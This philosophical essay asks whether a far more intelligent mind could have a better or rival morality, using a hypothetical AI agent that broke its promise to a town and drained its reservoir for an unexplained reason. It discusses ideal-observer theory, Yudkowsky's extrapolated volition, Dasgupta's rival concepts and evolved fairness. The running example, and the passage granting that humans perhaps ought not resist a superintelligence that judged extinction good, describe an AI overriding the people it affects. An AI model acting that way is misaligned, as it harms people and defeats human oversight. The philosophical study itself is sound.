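If a moral standard exists independently of every mind, it might be impossible for any mind to find. Roderick Firth proposed a standard more closely connected to minds in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. No such observer has to exist, because the claim is about how one would react if it existed.

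Firth's observer must first be omniscient about non-moral facts. It would know how many households lost their water, what the agent expected to happen and whether the agent meant to keep its promise. A reference entry on the theory, hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, explains why moral facts are excluded. If the observer knew them, the definition would be circular, because it would explain what is wrong by appeal to someone who already knew what was wrong.

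The observer must also be omnipercipient, meaning it can imagine every event and every possible outcome as vividly as if it were perceiving them. A person can know that ten thousand people lack water without being much affected, but the observer would grasp what the winter was like for each of them. It is disinterested, with no stake of its own and none on behalf of any particular party, so it can't be a shareholder in the agent's project or a cousin of the mayor. It is also dispassionate, so it doesn't feel emotions such as jealousy or a personal hatred of the agent. Finally, it is consistent, so it reacts the same way whenever it considers the same act.

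These five conditions don't determine how the observer will react. A mind could know everything, picture it all perfectly, take no sides and be consistently amused by suffering. Firth's sixth condition, that the observer be normal in all other respects, presumably excludes such a mind. A normal person who saw every detail of that winter would be distressed, and the theory relies on reactions of this kind.

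It is hard to say what this condition requires of a mind far more intelligent than any human. Human sympathy developed in people who could attend to only a few others at a time and who go numb when they hear about thousands. Hope and regret depend on not knowing how things will turn out. If somebody could picture every life on Earth at once and foresee how each would end, it isn't clear which of their remaining reactions would count as normal. The first two conditions change a mind so much that there may be no definite set of normal traits left for the sixth to preserve.

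If the observer has to be a normal human being apart from its knowledge and impartiality, the standard covers minds of every level only because humans apply their own psychology to all of them. A philosopher of the agent's kind could define an observer who was normal for that kind, and the two observers might disagree about the reservoir. If the observer doesn't have to be normal for any species, the definition again allows the amused observer.

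### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looks for a goal that someone could safely give to an extremely powerful AI. He starts from people as they are and asks how their wishes would develop. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

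Yudkowsky extends this idea to the whole of humankind. An AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and it would then go further:

- It would consider what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
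- It would consider how people would develop together, arguing with and influencing one another, instead of predicting what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- It would act only where the predictions converge and people's wishes support each other. This is not a majority vote, because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
- It would also respect people's wishes about which of their desires should count and how to interpret them.

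This extrapolation goes well beyond finding a diamond, and Yudkowsky describes several ways it could fail. He uses "spread" when nobody can predict what a person would come to want, and "muddle" when a person's wishes contradict each other, such as when a man wants a banana only as long as he doesn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation; at a medium distance, he would need a long education first; and at a long distance, he would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible".

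Only the last case matters across an intelligence gap, and Yudkowsky treats it with caution. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake for a reason nobody alive can understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. On this view, we should give more weight to a warning we can't understand than to an instruction we can't understand. Later in the same document, he removed his rules about this from the AI's starting design and made them features that people might choose afterwards, because he feared that such rules could make the design too hard to improve.

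Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to expose the kind of moral blind spot that he and Bostrom expect later civilisations to find in ours. He also says he can find no better account of the right answer to a moral question than the answer he would give if he had developed in these ways. But he starts from human wishes, and he gives no reason to expect that a different kind of mind would reach the same answers.

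Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend "ideal preference" theories, the broader family to which this proposal belongs. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles it is given, exactly and for ever, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill space with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. Philosophers have found unwelcome consequences in every other theory too, so Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that anyone could give the genie a safe answer in time.

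People also couldn't just tell the genie what they value, because they are often wrong about it. In one experiment, men pointed to whichever of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most of these men didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

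Muehlhauser and Helm list six advantages of extrapolating people's values instead of recording them. The result would reflect what people want after careful thought and leave room for moral progress, and it might remove contradictions within each person's wishes. It might also be simpler than present human values, and therefore easier to build into a machine, and it might bring different people's values closer together. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if a man who wants to worship Jesus and a man who wants to worship Allah both learned that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. But each man might still keep the moral outlook he learned with his religion.

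They set aside the question of what morality ultimately is and acknowledge that much of the work remains. Nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, how far those values would converge, or whether anyone could carry out the process without doing unacceptable harm. Across an intelligence gap, the choice of method is the most serious of these problems, because the many ways to make a person a thousand times more intelligent might produce people who want different things.

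### Objections to a fully informed judge

Philosophers had debated a similar idea about well-being for decades. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant. Such accounts are about a person's good, not morality, but many of the objections to them also apply to an ideal moral judge, because that judge also has to know what different lives are like for those who live them.

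David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value would want to improve those desires before relying on them. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time is independent of the watch, and a working watch tracks it more accurately. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with flat batteries would be right by definition. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good, their existing desires can't seem to be mistaken, and anyone who insists on better-informed desires must already believe in an independent standard.

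Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to Enoch that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet would love it after one bite. Researchers who want to know which ice cream a person likes best will clean his palate between flavours, even if they don't believe that one flavour is objectively best. This is a good answer, but it justifies only a limited kind of improvement. A man learns what pineapple is like by tasting it, but making him a thousand times more intelligent may change what he is capable of liking. The ice cream case gives no reason to judge his old tastes by his new ones.

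Sobel had already criticised such accounts himself in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Some experiences seem to give information that nobody can get any other way, so a fully informed judge would apparently have to live each of the lives it compares. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the paper with readers' comments, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The judge might live the lives in sequence and remember them all, or forget each one before starting the next.

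Neither kind of judge works well. A judge who remembers nine marriages cannot find out what it is like to marry once and know no other marriage. If the judge forgets, it can live each life as its owner would, but it may judge the lives differently at different times, and somebody then has to decide which judgement counts. Sobel also suspects that people can value things at all partly because of the limits that idealisation removes.

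Connie Rosati raised a related objection, which a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains with an example. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes your tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because you are choosing which sensibilities to develop. You normally have to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

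Rosati also argued that the judgements of a fully informed self lack authority over the person who receives them, because people's ideals about what sort of person to become can conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating such ideals as part of a person's motives, so that the informed self would take them into account. Yudkowsky similarly takes into account Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody.

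The most common defence against Sobel is that comparisons between lives need not be perfect or exact. The outline points out that his argument needs a judge who never errs, a requirement few moral theories could meet. One reader notes that we can easily see that a day spent with a good book is better than a day of beatings from angry baboons. Another suggests that some lives may have no exact ranking, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. These replies are convincing for lives that people have lived or can imagine, but much weaker for comparing a human life with that of a far more intelligent being, because nobody can point to an easy case of that comparison.

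### Seven ways to serve an ant

People find it hard to think about considerations beyond their own understanding, because they understand any example they can give. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* avoids this problem by putting humans in the superior position. He writes seven short memoirs narrated by imaginary humans who want to do what ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He aims to show how hard it would be to instruct a superintelligent AI, and he assumes that the humans obey.

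In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when a plague kills the ants, the humans can do nothing about it and carry on with their work. In the second, the humans have more freedom, and they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants would hate this if they could understand what an anteater farm is.

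In the next three memoirs, restrictions on what the humans may do prevent such surprises. In the third, the humans study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, but they still act on the ants' behalf only in the old ways. In the fourth, they may give the ants information but not intervene. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but fail to explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on what they have learned as long as the ants would recognise the action. They can steer a sick ant away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

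In the sixth memoir, the humans may do almost anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who remain on Earth and don't know what a planet is. The ants are finally safe, but Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills.

The seventh memoir comes closest to an ideal preference theory. Its narrator is a spaceship engineer who works under a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The Council gave up on asking the ants long ago, and instead interprets their behaviour and the few messages they can exchange with humans. It has decided, though some members disagreed, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to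 the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council has since moved on to what ants would want in the paradoxical situations of quantum mechanics.

The memoir's comedy depends on the Council being reasonable. The Council is well informed, wants to serve the ants, and lets people submit rival theories. But Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from any real ant that we might learn nothing from its preferences about what ants want. The Council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would be a human theory of what is good for ants and would owe little to the ants' concepts.

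If Conitzer is right, the difficulty is worse than ignorance. When Fred chooses the wrong box, learning one fact would correct him without making him a different person. An ant would have to acquire language and mathematics before it could have any opinion about light-speed travel. Many different minds could result from an ant learning these things, and nothing about the actual ant determines which of them is the right one to consult.

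Humans are in a better position than ants in one respect, because they already have wishes about situations they don't understand. They write wills for a future they can't foresee and tell doctors what to do if they lose the ability to decide. Yudkowsky's Fred has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but he would still object to somebody turning everything into paperclips. The townspeople can say that they don't want to lose their water, whatever the reason, or that they would accept the loss to save lives. Such wishes give an interpreter some guidance, but less when the agent's reason concerns something that has no counterpart in human life, which is the case the ants represent.

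### How far beyond us a mind could be

Some people expect the gap will never be so wide. Conitzer considers the possibility that an AI would understand every subject only about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People would then be less intelligent than the AI, but with enough effort and help they could still contribute usefully to its decisions. An ideal preference theory would have a much easier task, because the better-informed people it describes would be recognisable versions of ourselves.

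He sees two possible grounds for this expectation. The first is that human intelligence is already close to a limit, which he finds implausible given how recently human beings appeared. The second, which he finds more plausible, is that language, culture and some help from machines will let people go on learning without end. But this would close the gap only if human brains could learn everything significant, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He points out that a century after the invention of quantum physics, people still have little intuitive understanding of it.

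Quantum theory is a weaker example than it looks, because physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions and can check one another's work, even though they find it strange. The townspeople might similarly learn to check the agent's reasons without ever finding them natural. Conitzer's broader point still holds, because understanding one difficult theory doesn't show that people could understand them all.

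### If the true morality favoured our extinction

Conitzer notes that a moral realist might be more comfortable leaving the future to a superintelligence, because it might be inclined to act on the moral facts it discovered, either on its own or because its designers encouraged it to. But he asks whether we would accept the answer if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard.

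Dung accepts the consequence, saying that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist a superintelligence that brought it about. A realist should say this, because a standard independent of every species cannot guarantee any species a favourable result. A realist may still be more certain that human extinction would be terrible than of any argument to the contrary. They may also treat the lizards as evidence that the superintelligence has made a mistake, but they can't rule the lizards out in advance.

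Anyone who would still refuse after becoming certain that the answer was true can either admit that they care about something more than they care about morality, such as the survival of their own kind, or deny that "right" could mean anything so contrary to human concerns and move to a standard based on what people would endorse.

That standard offers more protection, but no guarantee. Yudkowsky's proposal begins with the wishes of living people, including their wish to go on living, and their extrapolated selves would have to agree strongly before the AI did anything so drastic. Sobel, however, raised the possibility that a fully informed self might find its ordinary self so pathetic that it would wish that self dead. The outline dismisses this as an anthropomorphism, which is fair, since contempt for the less able is a human failing that a better mind might lack. But if the better mind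 keeps nothing of human psychology, we can't predict its kindness any better than its contempt.

### What each standard implies about the reservoir

If the standard is independent of any species, it doesn't matter whether the agent needed the town. If the agent already meant in spring to break its promise, Kant could condemn the promise without knowing the agent's later reason. If it meant to keep its word and changed its mind in October, Kant would need to know the principle it then acted on. Sidgwick would weigh the harm to the town that winter against everything the draining achieved, including any benefit to beings the townspeople have never heard of. A realist who follows neither would still say that the draining was either wrong or not, even if the town never finds out which and the agent knew all along but didn't care.

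If the standard is what people would endorse with more knowledge and understanding, whether the draining was wrong depends on how much more the townspeople would have to understand. If they would accept the agent's reason after a thousand years of study, the draining was permissible, even though everyone living in the town objected to it. Yudkowsky's caution still counts against an agent that claims to act on the town's behalf, because it needed much better grounds for draining the reservoir than for leaving it alone. But if the reason rests on concepts that no human could acquire, there may be no fact about what the townspeople would think if they understood it. In that case, the draining was neither wrong nor permissible by this standard, even though it left ten thousand people without water all winter.

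## The view that very different minds would have different moralities

Realists and ideal-observer theorists disagree about where the moral standard comes from, but both assume that the town and the agent are asking the same question about the draining. Some philosophers doubt this. They think a very different mind could have its own moral concepts, so the agent and the town could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

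### Dasgupta's rival concepts

Shamik Dasgupta made this argument in *The Meta-Ethics of AI*, a draft he posted in 2020. Much of it later went into *Practical Nihilism*, forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*.

The argument begins with the history of our normative concepts, the ones we use to evaluate things and decide what to do. People developed concepts such as "reason", "wrong" and "moral status" while living with other people, and a different history could have produced different concepts. In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), Schwitzgebel suggests that human moral systems grew up around human beings and might fall into contradiction if radically different intelligences appeared. He discusses two writers who had responded to his posts on robot rights. Scott Bakker thinks our sense of blame depends on not seeing the physical processes that make an act inevitable, and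 Peter Hankins thinks blame requires an agent that remains the same person over time. A mind that could observe its own workings, or merge with other minds, might never have developed the concept of blame.

Dasgupta then imagines a mind with rivals to our concepts. It thinks about "shmoral status" instead of moral status, and acts on "shmeasons" instead of reasons. Suppose the agent by the reservoir thinks this way, and that shmoral status belongs to any pattern that exists nowhere else. The mud on the reservoir bed holds such a pattern, and the water was slowly destroying it. The townspeople say that draining the reservoir was wrong because ten thousand people have moral status and mud has none. The agent says that the mud had shmoral status, which gave it a decisive shmeason to drain the water. Both statements are true, and further facts about mud or thirst won't end the dispute, because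 each side can accept them all and keep its verdict.

The remaining question is which concepts to use. The town can't settle it by saying that everyone ought to act on reasons, because "ought" is one of the town's own concepts, and the agent can say just as truly that everyone "shmought" to act on shmeasons. Dasgupta concludes that the question has no right answer. In *Practical Nihilism* he goes further and denies that there are right answers about what to do, who to be or what to value.

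Dasgupta contrasts parochial ethics, which works within one community's concepts, with cosmopolitan ethics, which would establish what any mind is answerable to, whatever concepts it began with. The town's verdict on the draining is sound parochial ethics, but he thinks there is no cosmopolitan ethics. This doesn't mean that everything is permitted, because "permitted" is also a parochial word, and by the town's concepts nobody may leave ten thousand people without water to save mud.

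If he is right, "superhuman morality" is ambiguous. The agent might know better than any human which beings have moral status but still act only on shmeasons, just as a historian can know the rules of a dead religion better than its followers did without obeying them. Or it might be exceptionally good at finding shmeasons, which the town has no reason to call a moral ability.

### Whether reality favours some concepts

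Many realists would deny that the two sets of concepts have equal standing. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, separates two positions that realists tend to conflate. A "mere" realist believes in mind-independent normative truths, which allows for equally mind-independent truths about what one shmought to do. An "ardent" realist also believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting, so that only one community's concepts are privileged.

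It is hard to say what this privilege is. If it is normative, meaning that we ought to use the privileged concepts, the other community can reply that we shmought to use its concepts. If it is descriptive, someone deciding how to act can ask why that description should make a difference. For example, an ardent realist might propose that the privileged concepts are those that appear in the simplest complete theory of the universe. Someone who acts on shmeasons could accept this and continue to do so, or propose a different description that their own concepts satisfy. Dasgupta has raised a related problem for realists who believe in non-natural moral properties, arguing that such properties would have no authority over us.

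Eklund gives most attention to a reply about meaning. He uses "normative role" for whatever is distinctive about how words like "ought" are used, including their part in guiding action. Perhaps any two words with the same normative role must refer to the same property. The agent's "shmought" would then be its word for "ought", and at least one side would be mistaken about the draining. But the leading theories of how moral words get their reference also appeal to other things, such as what causes people to use them, and it seems mysterious how a word's part in guiding action could determine which property it refers to. Even if it could, a more exotic community might have no word corresponding to "ought" and still have a system of concepts that led it to act in ways we find abhorrent. A far more intelligent agent seems more likely to be like this community than to have a word that matches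 our "ought".

In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's 2017 book of the same name, McPherson says the possibility of such alternatives raises the question of whether our concepts are the best ones for the job. Two sets of concepts are easiest to compare when they have the same job. The town's concepts help people live together with a limited supply of water, and the agent's may not serve any purpose like that. McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* defends the ardent realist and argues that no special claims about reference are necessary. Eklund doubts that there is any reasonable way out. One option is to say that privilege exists but nobody can express what it is, which he calls rather desperate.

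### Would the two sides really disagree?

Dasgupta's argument requires the town and the agent to mean different things by their moral words. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons suggests that people would not interpret the dispute that way. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water" they mean XYZ, so a visitor from Earth who says that water is H₂O isn't contradicting them.

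Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another. They suppose that the property governing our use of these words concerns the consequences of acts, while the one governing the inhabitants' use concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences, because the inhabitants are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. The example challenges a theory, associated with the realist Richard Boyd, that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to save five lives, and a Twin Earthling says that it is wrong. Boyd's theory implies that they are talking past each other, as they would be if they used "water" for different substances, but to most people they sound as if they disagree.

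If they do disagree, "wrong" probably means the same thing on both planets, and Dasgupta's argument fails for any mind that uses moral words as we do. His defenders could reply that people can disagree without contradicting each other. Two people may agree on everything a racehorse has done but argue about whether it is an athlete, because they differ over how to use the word. That matters if somebody is about to give out a prize for athletes. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell think many moral disputes work like this. The town and the agent might be arguing over which concepts should decide what happens to the water. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are also much like us. They feel guilt, make promises and criticise each other, so our reaction to them is weak evidence about an agent that may do none of these things.

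Expressivists explain this more simply by saying that the two speakers express opposed attitudes to the same act. Eklund thinks this doesn't help the ardent realist. His example is R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements by nature prescribe conduct, apply universally and override other considerations. Hare tried to derive from this a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Even if the derivation worked, another community could make judgements of a slightly different type, and Hare would have to explain why anyone should make moral judgements instead of those.

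### Coherent agents with repugnant values

Sharon Street arrives at a similar conclusion without inventing new concepts. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value, once they know the facts and have removed any conflicts among their values. In a 2009 paper she defended this view by considering characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Another, from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and makes no mistake of fact or logic. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people, while everybody else has reason to stop him because their values are different.

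People find this hard to accept, but Street would expect that reaction from anyone with ordinary human values, so it does little to refute her. The eccentrics don't refute realism either. A realist can say that Caligula is coherent and wrong, just as a map can be consistent and show a coast that doesn't exist. But the eccentrics do make it less plausible that greater intelligence would lead very different minds to agree. Greater intelligence might remove every conflict from an agent's values and still leave the agent wanting something terrible. Firth's ideal observers could also react differently from one another, unless his requirement that they be normal excludes the eccentrics.

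### Lu's framework for a machine's own ethics

We need to know whether the agent has an ethics at all, or only rules that somebody installed, before we can ask whether its ethics is a rival to the town's. Lu's test is whether the agent can derive moral principles, form intentions based on them and revise them. Lu supports this test by comparison with board games. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers explained its success by brute-force search and human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo and its successors found moves in the game of Go that professionals then studied and adopted, and people began to say that the program had insight into the game. In Lu's view, a machine similarly has its own ethics when principles it worked out for itself best explain its judgements in new cases, and when people can learn from those judgements. The requirement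 that people can learn from the machine fits a small gap in intelligence better than a large one. Go players could adopt AlphaGo's moves because they could see that the moves won games, but the townspeople have no comparable way to check the draining.

Lu then divides metaethics into four domains according to whose ethics is in question and who is asking. Humans can ask about the nature of human ethics, as metaethics has always done, or of a machine's ethics, and a machine can ask about either as well. The answers may differ between domains. For example, a superintelligence might find it easy to conclude that all human moral claims are false, because it would still have its own ethics to secure fairness and cooperation, while a human error theorist has no other ethics to use instead.

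Existing theories of moral judgement don't transfer easily from humans to machines. Expressivism has trouble with a mind that may lack emotions and desires. Its usual rivals explain moral judgements as beliefs, and Lu points out that a machine may not have beliefs in the human sense either. Lu also thinks that what counts as a natural fact differs between species, so a machine would count only what it could specify in terms of data and algorithms. This seems overstated, since brains and computers are both physical objects that either kind of mind could study.

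Lu finds relativism "not entirely adequate" in its current form for a mind that judges differently from humans. Relativism seems like the obvious theory because people could treat a superintelligence as another culture, but Lu objects that nobody can imagine growing up in that culture. In Lu's view, relativism can describe the disagreement, but it can't justify the machine's verdict to people or help them decide how to respond.

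This criticism defeats one motive for relativism but does not refute the theory itself. Harman's version depends on agreements, and we can see that the agent never entered into one without imagining another upbringing. Dasgupta's argument requires only that rival concepts be possible, so the townspeople don't have to imagine having them. Lu also warns that relativism would not follow if humans and machines turned out to have very different kinds of ethics, because one side might be badly mistaken. The two might come to agree on some matters if both tested their judgements against reasons, counterexamples and the demand for consistency.

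### Foot and Davidson on the limits of difference

Dasgupta's argument assumes that a morality could have almost any content. Philippa Foot denied this in *Moral Beliefs*, an essay from the late 1950s. She pointed out that people can be proud only of what they see as in some way their own and as some kind of achievement or advantage. If a man claims to be proud of the sky, we wonder whether he thinks he saved it from falling. Without such a thought, his feeling isn't pride, however strong it is. Foot believed that moral words have limits of the same kind. If somebody tells us that clasping one's hands three times an hour is a good deed, we don't know what he means by "good" until he connects the clasping with human good or harm, so we don't conclude that he has unusual morals.

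The agent's concern for mud seems very similar to the hand-clasping. If the agent can't connect unique patterns with anyone's good, shmoral status is no more a rival to moral status than the offside rule is, because the agent has a powerful preoccupation rather than a morality like the town's.

Donald Davidson reached a similar limit by asking how anyone understands a speaker. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time. She can do neither without assuming that the speaker is mostly right, as she sees things. In Davidson's example, two friends watch a ketch sail past and one admires the handsome "yawl". If his eyesight is good, the other should probably conclude that he uses "yawl" for ketches, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. People can make sense of a disagreement only against a background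 of agreement, and Davidson later extended this argument from beliefs to values. If a linguist translated an alien word as "wrong", then found that the aliens applied it to gratitude and to feeding children but never to cruelty, she would have excellent evidence that her translation was bad.

Together these arguments are a problem for the view that a morality could be wholly alien to ours. If the agent's practice is enough like ours for us to recognise it as a morality, the two sides already share a great deal and can argue about the rest in the ordinary way. If the practice is too different for us to recognise it as a morality, then the two sides have no moral disagreement.

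This argument works well against the idea that minds could differ in all their beliefs, but less well against deep differences on a single subject. Davidson's interpreter needs agreement across a speaker's beliefs as a whole. The agent speaks the town's language and agrees with the townspeople about pumps, rainfall and what month it is, which may be enough for them to understand it while disagreeing about what matters. An interpreter may also find no agreement because she isn't clever enough. Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand the theory of relativity, and a follower of Davidson among them might conclude that there was nothing to understand. If the townspeople find no agreement with the agent about what matters, they could be making the same mistake.

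Dasgupta could also stop calling the agent's practice a morality. The practice would still have led the agent to drain the reservoir, and someone deciding how to live could still ask whether to adopt it. Eklund's exotic community raises the same problem, even though it has no close counterparts of our concepts. But this reply is a large concession, because Dasgupta can no longer say that the agent has a different morality, only that it has something else in place of one. The agent's practice would then not be an example of "superhuman morality".

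### What would make an alien practice a morality

One answer is that a practice is a morality if it guides its followers' conduct, takes priority over their other aims, and gives them grounds for criticising one another. The townspeople might recognise such a practice without understanding its content if they saw the agent repeatedly give up things it wanted in order to follow a rule. But this test is too broad. People could feel guilty about missing an hour's hand-clasping, and Dung's paperclip-making machine ranks paperclips above everything else. An agent with no others of its kind to criticise may also be unable to meet the third condition.

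The alternative is to define morality by its content, so that a rule counts as moral only if it concerns harm and benefit. This excludes rules about clasping hands or making paperclips. It fits poorly with some human rules about purity or the treatment of the dead, although people who keep such rules can often name someone they would wrong by breaking them. The test is harder to apply across a large gap in intelligence, because recognising harm to a being requires some idea of what is good for it. Foot wrote about human good and harm, but here the test would have to cover anything that can fare well or badly, including beings whose welfare the townspeople might not recognise.

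The most plausible test combines the two. A practice is a morality if it guides conduct with some priority over the agent's other aims, and does so at least partly out of regard for how others fare. This test supplies a criterion missing from Lu's account, which requires moral reasoning, moral intentions and moral reflection but doesn't specify what makes any of them moral. A machine that derived, followed and revised principles about paperclips would reason, form intentions and reflect, but Lu's account gives no basis for deciding whether any of this was moral.

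Very different minds could pass the combined test and still differ enormously. They might disagree about which beings count, how to compare a billion slight harms with one terrible harm, or whether those who don't yet exist matter as much as the living. Rival moralities are therefore possible, but they have a common subject, and the town could describe at least part of the disagreement in its own terms. Sharing a subject doesn't determine whose weighting is correct, so a smaller version of Dasgupta's question remains.

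### If the agent had a morality of its own

On this view, the townspeople can truly say that draining the reservoir was wrong, and the agent can truly say that by its own standard it did what it should. If it acted for the sake of the mud alone, its standard isn't a morality, so the agent is dangerous to the town but presents no rival moral verdict to consider. If it acted to protect other beings, the two sides disagree about how much those beings' interests weigh against the town's going without water for a winter. Dasgupta would say that nothing settles which weighting to use. An ardent realist would say that something does, but would struggle to explain what.

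The agent's own concepts do less to excuse what it did in spring. It knew the town's language well enough to reassure people, so it presumably knew what they would count as a promise. By the town's standard it broke a promise, even if it has no concept of promising. Whether it has a moral case against the town's verdict depends on whom the draining was meant to benefit, and it has told the town only that it had a reason.

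## Does the evolved origin of moral judgement limit its reach?

If the town and the agent weigh the same interests differently, the townspeople may wonder how far to trust their own weighting. Their anger at the broken promise came quickly and felt certain, but that kind of anger evolved as their ancestors dealt with other people, never with anything like the agent.

One argument against trusting evolved moral judgement starts from moral heuristics, which are quick rules of judgement that work well in the conditions in which they arose. On this argument, the rules evolved in dealings among near-equals, so they give people no reliable verdict about a far greater mind, or no meaningful verdict at all. Anthropologists, economists and biologists can test the claims about how the rules arose and what conditions they suit. The conclusion also needs philosophical support, though "no reliable verdict"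 needs much less than "no meaningful verdict".

### The same rules in sixty societies

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research on moral psychology, gives the usual account of how morality began. Humans depended on one another to survive, so natural selection favoured a tendency to cooperate, and people needed ways to tell who else was likely to cooperate.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for traces of this history in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting what others already possess. In 962 cases the researchers could tell whether people thought the behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of those people thought it good. The exception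 came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

Such records can't establish how the rules arose. Societies that faced the same problems might have invented the same rules and passed them on by teaching rather than through genes. But the argument requires only that the rules spread because they helped people live together, and the records support that well enough. The records fit less well with the idea that the rules suit only near-equals, because deferring to superiors is a rule for people of unequal rank, and helping kin includes looking after babies.

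### Fair shares for weaker partners

Fairness is the best candidate for a rule that depends on the parties being nearly equal. One explanation is that it evolved through partner choice, because people prefer not to work with anyone who keeps too much of what two partners produce together. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, asked whether partner choice would protect the weak.

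In one simulation, members of a population meet at random and try to agree on how to divide a benefit. The stronger of the two always proposes the division, and the weaker either accepts it or looks for another partner. Those who accumulate more benefits leave more offspring, who inherit their tendencies to make and refuse offers. At the start, the strong offered the weak nothing. When finding a new partner was quick compared with the length of a partnership, offers rose over thousands of generations until the weak received nearly half. When it was slow, the strong kept offering very little.

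A simplified calculation explains the result. Let each partnership produce 1 unit, let x be the fraction of the population that is weak, and let G be what a weak individual gets from a partnership on average. Refusing an offer means waiting for another partner, which reduces the value of the next partnership by a factor δ, between 0 and 1. A strong proposer therefore has to offer a weak partner only δG. Two weak partners are equally likely to be the proposer, so each gets 1/2 on average. This gives

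G = x/2 + (1 − x)δG,

and the strong proposer's offer is

δG = δx / (2(1 − δ + δx)).

If half the population is weak, the offer is about 0.41 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.17 when δ is 0.5. As δ approaches 1, the offer approaches one half, even if few other individuals are weak. In the simulations, the division stayed nearly equal when only 5% of the population was weak.

Fairness can evolve between partners of very different strength, as long as the weaker one can find another partner. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people choose partners roughly as this explanation requires. Offered a rich but stingy partner or a poor but fair one, they tended to choose the fair one. This preference was especially strong when the partners' wealth could change, so it might be weaker towards a partner whose advantage was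 permanent.

With one agent among ten thousand townspeople, x is almost 1, and the formula gives the town about δ/2 of whatever it produces with the agent. That is nearly half if δ is close to 1, as it is when the townspeople lose little by turning the agent down and working with one another. But two of the model's assumptions fail at the reservoir. Debove and colleagues say that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to deal with them, and the agent took the water by force. They also assume that two weak partners produce as much as a weak one and a strong one, but no two townspeople could match what the agent can do. According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, partner choice favours shares in proportion to contributions, so people who applied that rule to the agent might have to give it almost everything.

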